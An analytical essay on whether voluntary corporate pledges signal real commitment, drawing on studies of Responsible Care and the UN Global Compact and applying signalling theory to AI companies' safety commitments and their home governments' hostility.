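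Government hostility may also harm some signatories more than others. Officials may ignore a company that signs but quietly does what they want, and punish one that refuses a request. If hostility does 5 units of harm to the careful company and only 1 to the careless one, both sign. A company may also profit from defying an unpopular government, in which case its defiance is a smaller sacrifice than it appears and weaker evidence of its commitment.

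The American signatories of the Seoul commitments on AI signed in 2024, when their government supported the commitments, so signing did not require this kind of sacrifice. Staying after the government changed its position does not necessarily reveal much more about them, because leaving is embarrassing. If a careless company would lose 2 by leaving and only 1 by staying, it will stay. It can remain on the list of signatories, say nothing and do very little. To learn more, outsiders have to look for conduct that a careless company would avoid.

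### Who joined Responsible Care?

The theory predicts that careless companies will be keen to join a scheme that doesn't punish cheating. The American chemical industry's main trade association created such a scheme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

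Under Responsible Care, every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no limits on pollution, and companies assessed their own progress. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Responsible Care is a comparison case, since there is no sign that the US government objected to it.

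King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, as were larger and better-known companies. Membership was therefore weak evidence that a company was dirtier than its competitors, though King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more accurately.

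Members also reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies on the few that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so slower improvement does not mean that members were getting worse.

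Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. They tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being measured. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may have more reason to join, and joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the scheme. A change in pollution at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to be an effect of membership, provided that what Dow does in New Jersey does not affect Louisiana in some other way.

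By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equalled nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some of its tests. None of these studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

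A pledge could make pollution worse by reducing outside pressure. King and Lenox call membership a possible "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. A company that campaigners might otherwise single out can point to its membership and put less effort into cleaning up.

The evidence on accidents is much more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The size of the effect is again uncertain, because a simpler comparison of members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66. The results probably differ from those for pollution because emissions mostly harm other people, while an explosion damages the company's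 own plant, which gives even a careless company a reason to keep that part of its promise.

#### What changed when outsiders checked

Responsible Care later required independent auditors to check its members. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) dates the change to 2005 and cites a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. This fits the worked example, where a higher expected penalty makes cheating less attractive.

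In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argues that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, as well as on auditors. He and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with an American nuclear power companies' scheme that had a federal regulator behind it, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry's association twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

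When a home government rejects a pledge, companies have more to lose by signing it, which should discourage careless ones. But the rejection usually also removes the government's threat to punish companies that break the pledge, so cheating becomes safer. Someone else, such as an auditor, a court or a foreign regulator, then has to hold companies to it.

### What joining the UN Global Compact shows

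The UN Global Compact requires even less of companies. Since 2000, they have joined by sending a letter in which their chief executive supports its principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must report on their progress every year, but the UN does not verify the reports. According to Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, more than 10,000 companies had joined by 2020, and even the largest paid an annual fee of only $20,000.

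Berliner and Prakash studied 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which were members. They used ratings that separately count a company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses at its suppliers. A company can usually gain a strength cheaply, but removing a concern may require expensive changes to its main business.

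Relative to non-members, companies that joined the Compact saw their strengths rise by 1.45 standard deviations, but their concerns also rose by 0.71. They took more of the cheap measures, but their record on the expensive ones got worse. Companies with more concerns had also been more likely to join, as the dirtier chemical companies had been.

With only 42 members, a few companies could have heavily influenced the result. Analysts may also look harder for faults in a company that advertises its principles. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and still found more concerns among members, although the result was less certain. Concerns rose by 0.49 standard deviations when they compared members only with companies of similar size and profits, and by 0.36 when they also matched companies by industry. The effect was smaller in these comparisons, but joining did not reduce a company's concerns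 in any of them.

Thrall found a benefit that these ratings do not capture. Among the world's largest multinationals, members of the Compact were at least 14.6 percentage points more likely than others to respond publicly to allegations of human rights abuse. Responding risks drawing attention to the allegation, but it costs much less than fixing a supply chain. Thrall argues that members respond more often because they can borrow legitimacy from the UN. Many cite their membership to argue that an abuse was an exception.

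In Thrall's account, legitimacy comes from an international body, so a company whose own government rejects a pledge could still get some of it from the UN or from the foreign governments that support the pledge. However, a public answer shows only that the company is willing to discuss the problem, not that it has stopped the abuse.

### Does the home country affect who joins?

If companies needed their government's approval, membership should be lower in countries whose governments dislike the sponsor of the pledge. Evidence from the UN Global Compact is mixed. Bennie, Bernhagen and Mitchell (2007), in *The Logic of Transnational Action*, studied the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that politics at home, including how favourably people viewed the UN, affected whether companies joined. But Bernhagen, Mitchell and Thissen-Smits (2013), in *Corporate citizens and the UN Global Compact*,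 compared 145 countries and found no evidence that a country's relationship with the UN explained how many of its companies joined. Participation was higher in democracies and in countries where groups that act as a counterweight to business had also joined.

The later study covers far more countries but includes all kinds of companies, while the earlier one covers only very large companies, which have more contact with the UN and their own governments. Both measure the general political climate rather than punishment for joining, so the Compact is a comparison case. The studies suggest that a government's coolness towards a sponsor makes an undemanding pledge only slightly harder to sign. In the worked example, that would be hostility close to zero, at which careless companies still sign. The studies can't show what happens when hostility rises to 5 or 8.

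Pressure from abroad may matter more once a company has joined. In *MNEs' CSR Decoupling*, He and Li followed 305 listed members of the Compact from 36 home countries between 2007 and 2018 and looked at violations in 117 host countries. They found that pressure from campaigners and other interested groups in a host country discouraged companies from breaking the principles there. A company with an indifferent government at home may therefore still face a penalty for cheating in countries where people are watching it, though that does little for people affected elsewhere.

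### Signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to AI. It uses four kinds of cost that Quek (2021) developed for relations between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The table gives CSET's examples and adds how a hostile home government might change each cost for a company.

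| Kind of cost | When does the sender pay? | Example in AI | Possible effect of a hostile home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A smaller penalty, because the government won't punish a breach |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Building testing facilities | Little, once the company has spent the money |
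| Instalment cost | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Each further year becomes more expensive |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may recover the money | More interpretable models | Fewer chances to recover it, for example through government contracts |

Most international AI pledges have consequences for a company only if it breaks them and someone notices and objects. This makes them the kind of signal most exposed to the problem in Responsible Care. Committing resources in ways a careless company would avoid is better evidence of care. For instance, a careful company that gives an outside evaluator continuing access loses some privacy and staff time, but a careless one could lose its reputation.

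CSET's private-sector example was Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. The delay is better evidence than a promise, but outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it cost or whether the model was ready for sale.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two reasons why any promise about very powerful AI is hard to believe. The paper is about how the United States could reassure rival states, but both reasons also apply to companies. First, the technology may change the stakes. A company that would lose $5 billion by breaking a promise has a strong reason to keep it today, but perhaps not if a future model is worth $500 billion. Second, intentions can change. Companies replace their executives, gain new investors and rewrite their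 policies, so a signal that was honest when the company sent it may be out of date two years later. Signalling models usually leave out this possibility because they assume that a careful company stays careful.

Governments also change their positions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes two American measures from June of that year. On 2 June, an executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer could therefore please the administration by accepting tests and still lose government contracts for keeping a safety limit. If companies can't predict how much hostility a pledge will bring, outsiders can infer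 less from the decision to sign.

### Employees, customers and rivals

The worked example has a single audience, but real companies have several, and each wants to know something different. The same evidence may attract one and alarm another.

A developer's employees are probably the hardest to fool, because some of them can see whether it follows its procedures. They rely less on a public pledge to judge its intentions, though keeping one at a sacrifice may help the company recruit and retain people who care about safety. Even insiders can miss a great deal, as Yahoo's security team reportedly did when the company began searching users' email.

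Customers mostly want a product that works, does not harm them and will still be available next year. Few will pay more for a promise that mainly protects other people. Business customers may see a dispute with the home government as a risk, as many of Anthropic's did. The losses that made Anthropic's limits more credible also made the company look like a less dependable supplier.

Believing the pledge may encourage a rival to race, so credibility among rivals may be worth less than 10 to the company that signs, and could even harm it. A conditional pledge avoids some of this loss if each company can check on the other, but a company could not infer from a home government's hostility towards its rival how fast that rival was training its next model.

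### Should a foreign state read a company's pledge as its country's?

A host government such as Britain's reads a company's pledge to learn whether the company will protect people in the host country. It can judge this by studying the company's own conduct and the chance that the company's home government will override the promise. A strategic rival such as China may want to know whether the United States intends to use advanced AI against it, and a company's pledge is poor evidence of that.

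Some foreign observers treat American companies as part of the state. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers saw the abilities of its developer, Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. This view is understandable as a judgement about capability, because the US government can buy technology from American companies and might be able to compel them to supply it. But that doesn't mean the government shares the companies' intentions. CSET warns that the companies leading AI development may have interests that conflict with those of their home countries.

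A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weight a pledge might deserve. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States will use AI with restraint. American companies would make a certain pledge 60 per cent of the time under a restrained government and 40 per cent of the time under an aggressive one. The pledge should raise the estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. If the US government then rejects the pledge, which a restrained government would do 10 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 50 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 23 per cent. The rejection outweighs the pledge because it is direct evidence of what the government wants.

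A home government's refusal to back a pledge can also mislead. The United States praised the aims of the Christchurch Call but said it stayed out because of free speech. If such objections would lead restrained governments to reject the pledge 30 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 47 per cent, close to where it began. A foreign government should therefore examine why the home government refused before drawing conclusions about its intentions.

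CSET notes that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make a commitment more credible. When a home government declines to endorse a pledge, the messages usually conflict. This is less of a problem in China, where the government quietly supported the 2024 safety commitments. A foreign reader can reasonably treat those commitments as a hint of official policy, but would be wrong to assume that an American pledge works the same way. A Chinese official, for example, could misread an American company's restraint as a promise from Washington.

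One company's restraint does not necessarily limit its government, since the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper by an OpenAI employee, argues that general-purpose models make a state's intentions hard to discern because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. A foreign state would need to know whether all the capable suppliers had made the same promise and whether the government could override them.

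Foreign governments can still learn from a company's pledge what is feasible, as American officials did from DuPont's promise on CFCs. If an American developer lets outside evaluators examine its models and continues to compete, other governments learn that such access need not ruin a company. They can use that information when they write their own laws or negotiate with a later American administration.
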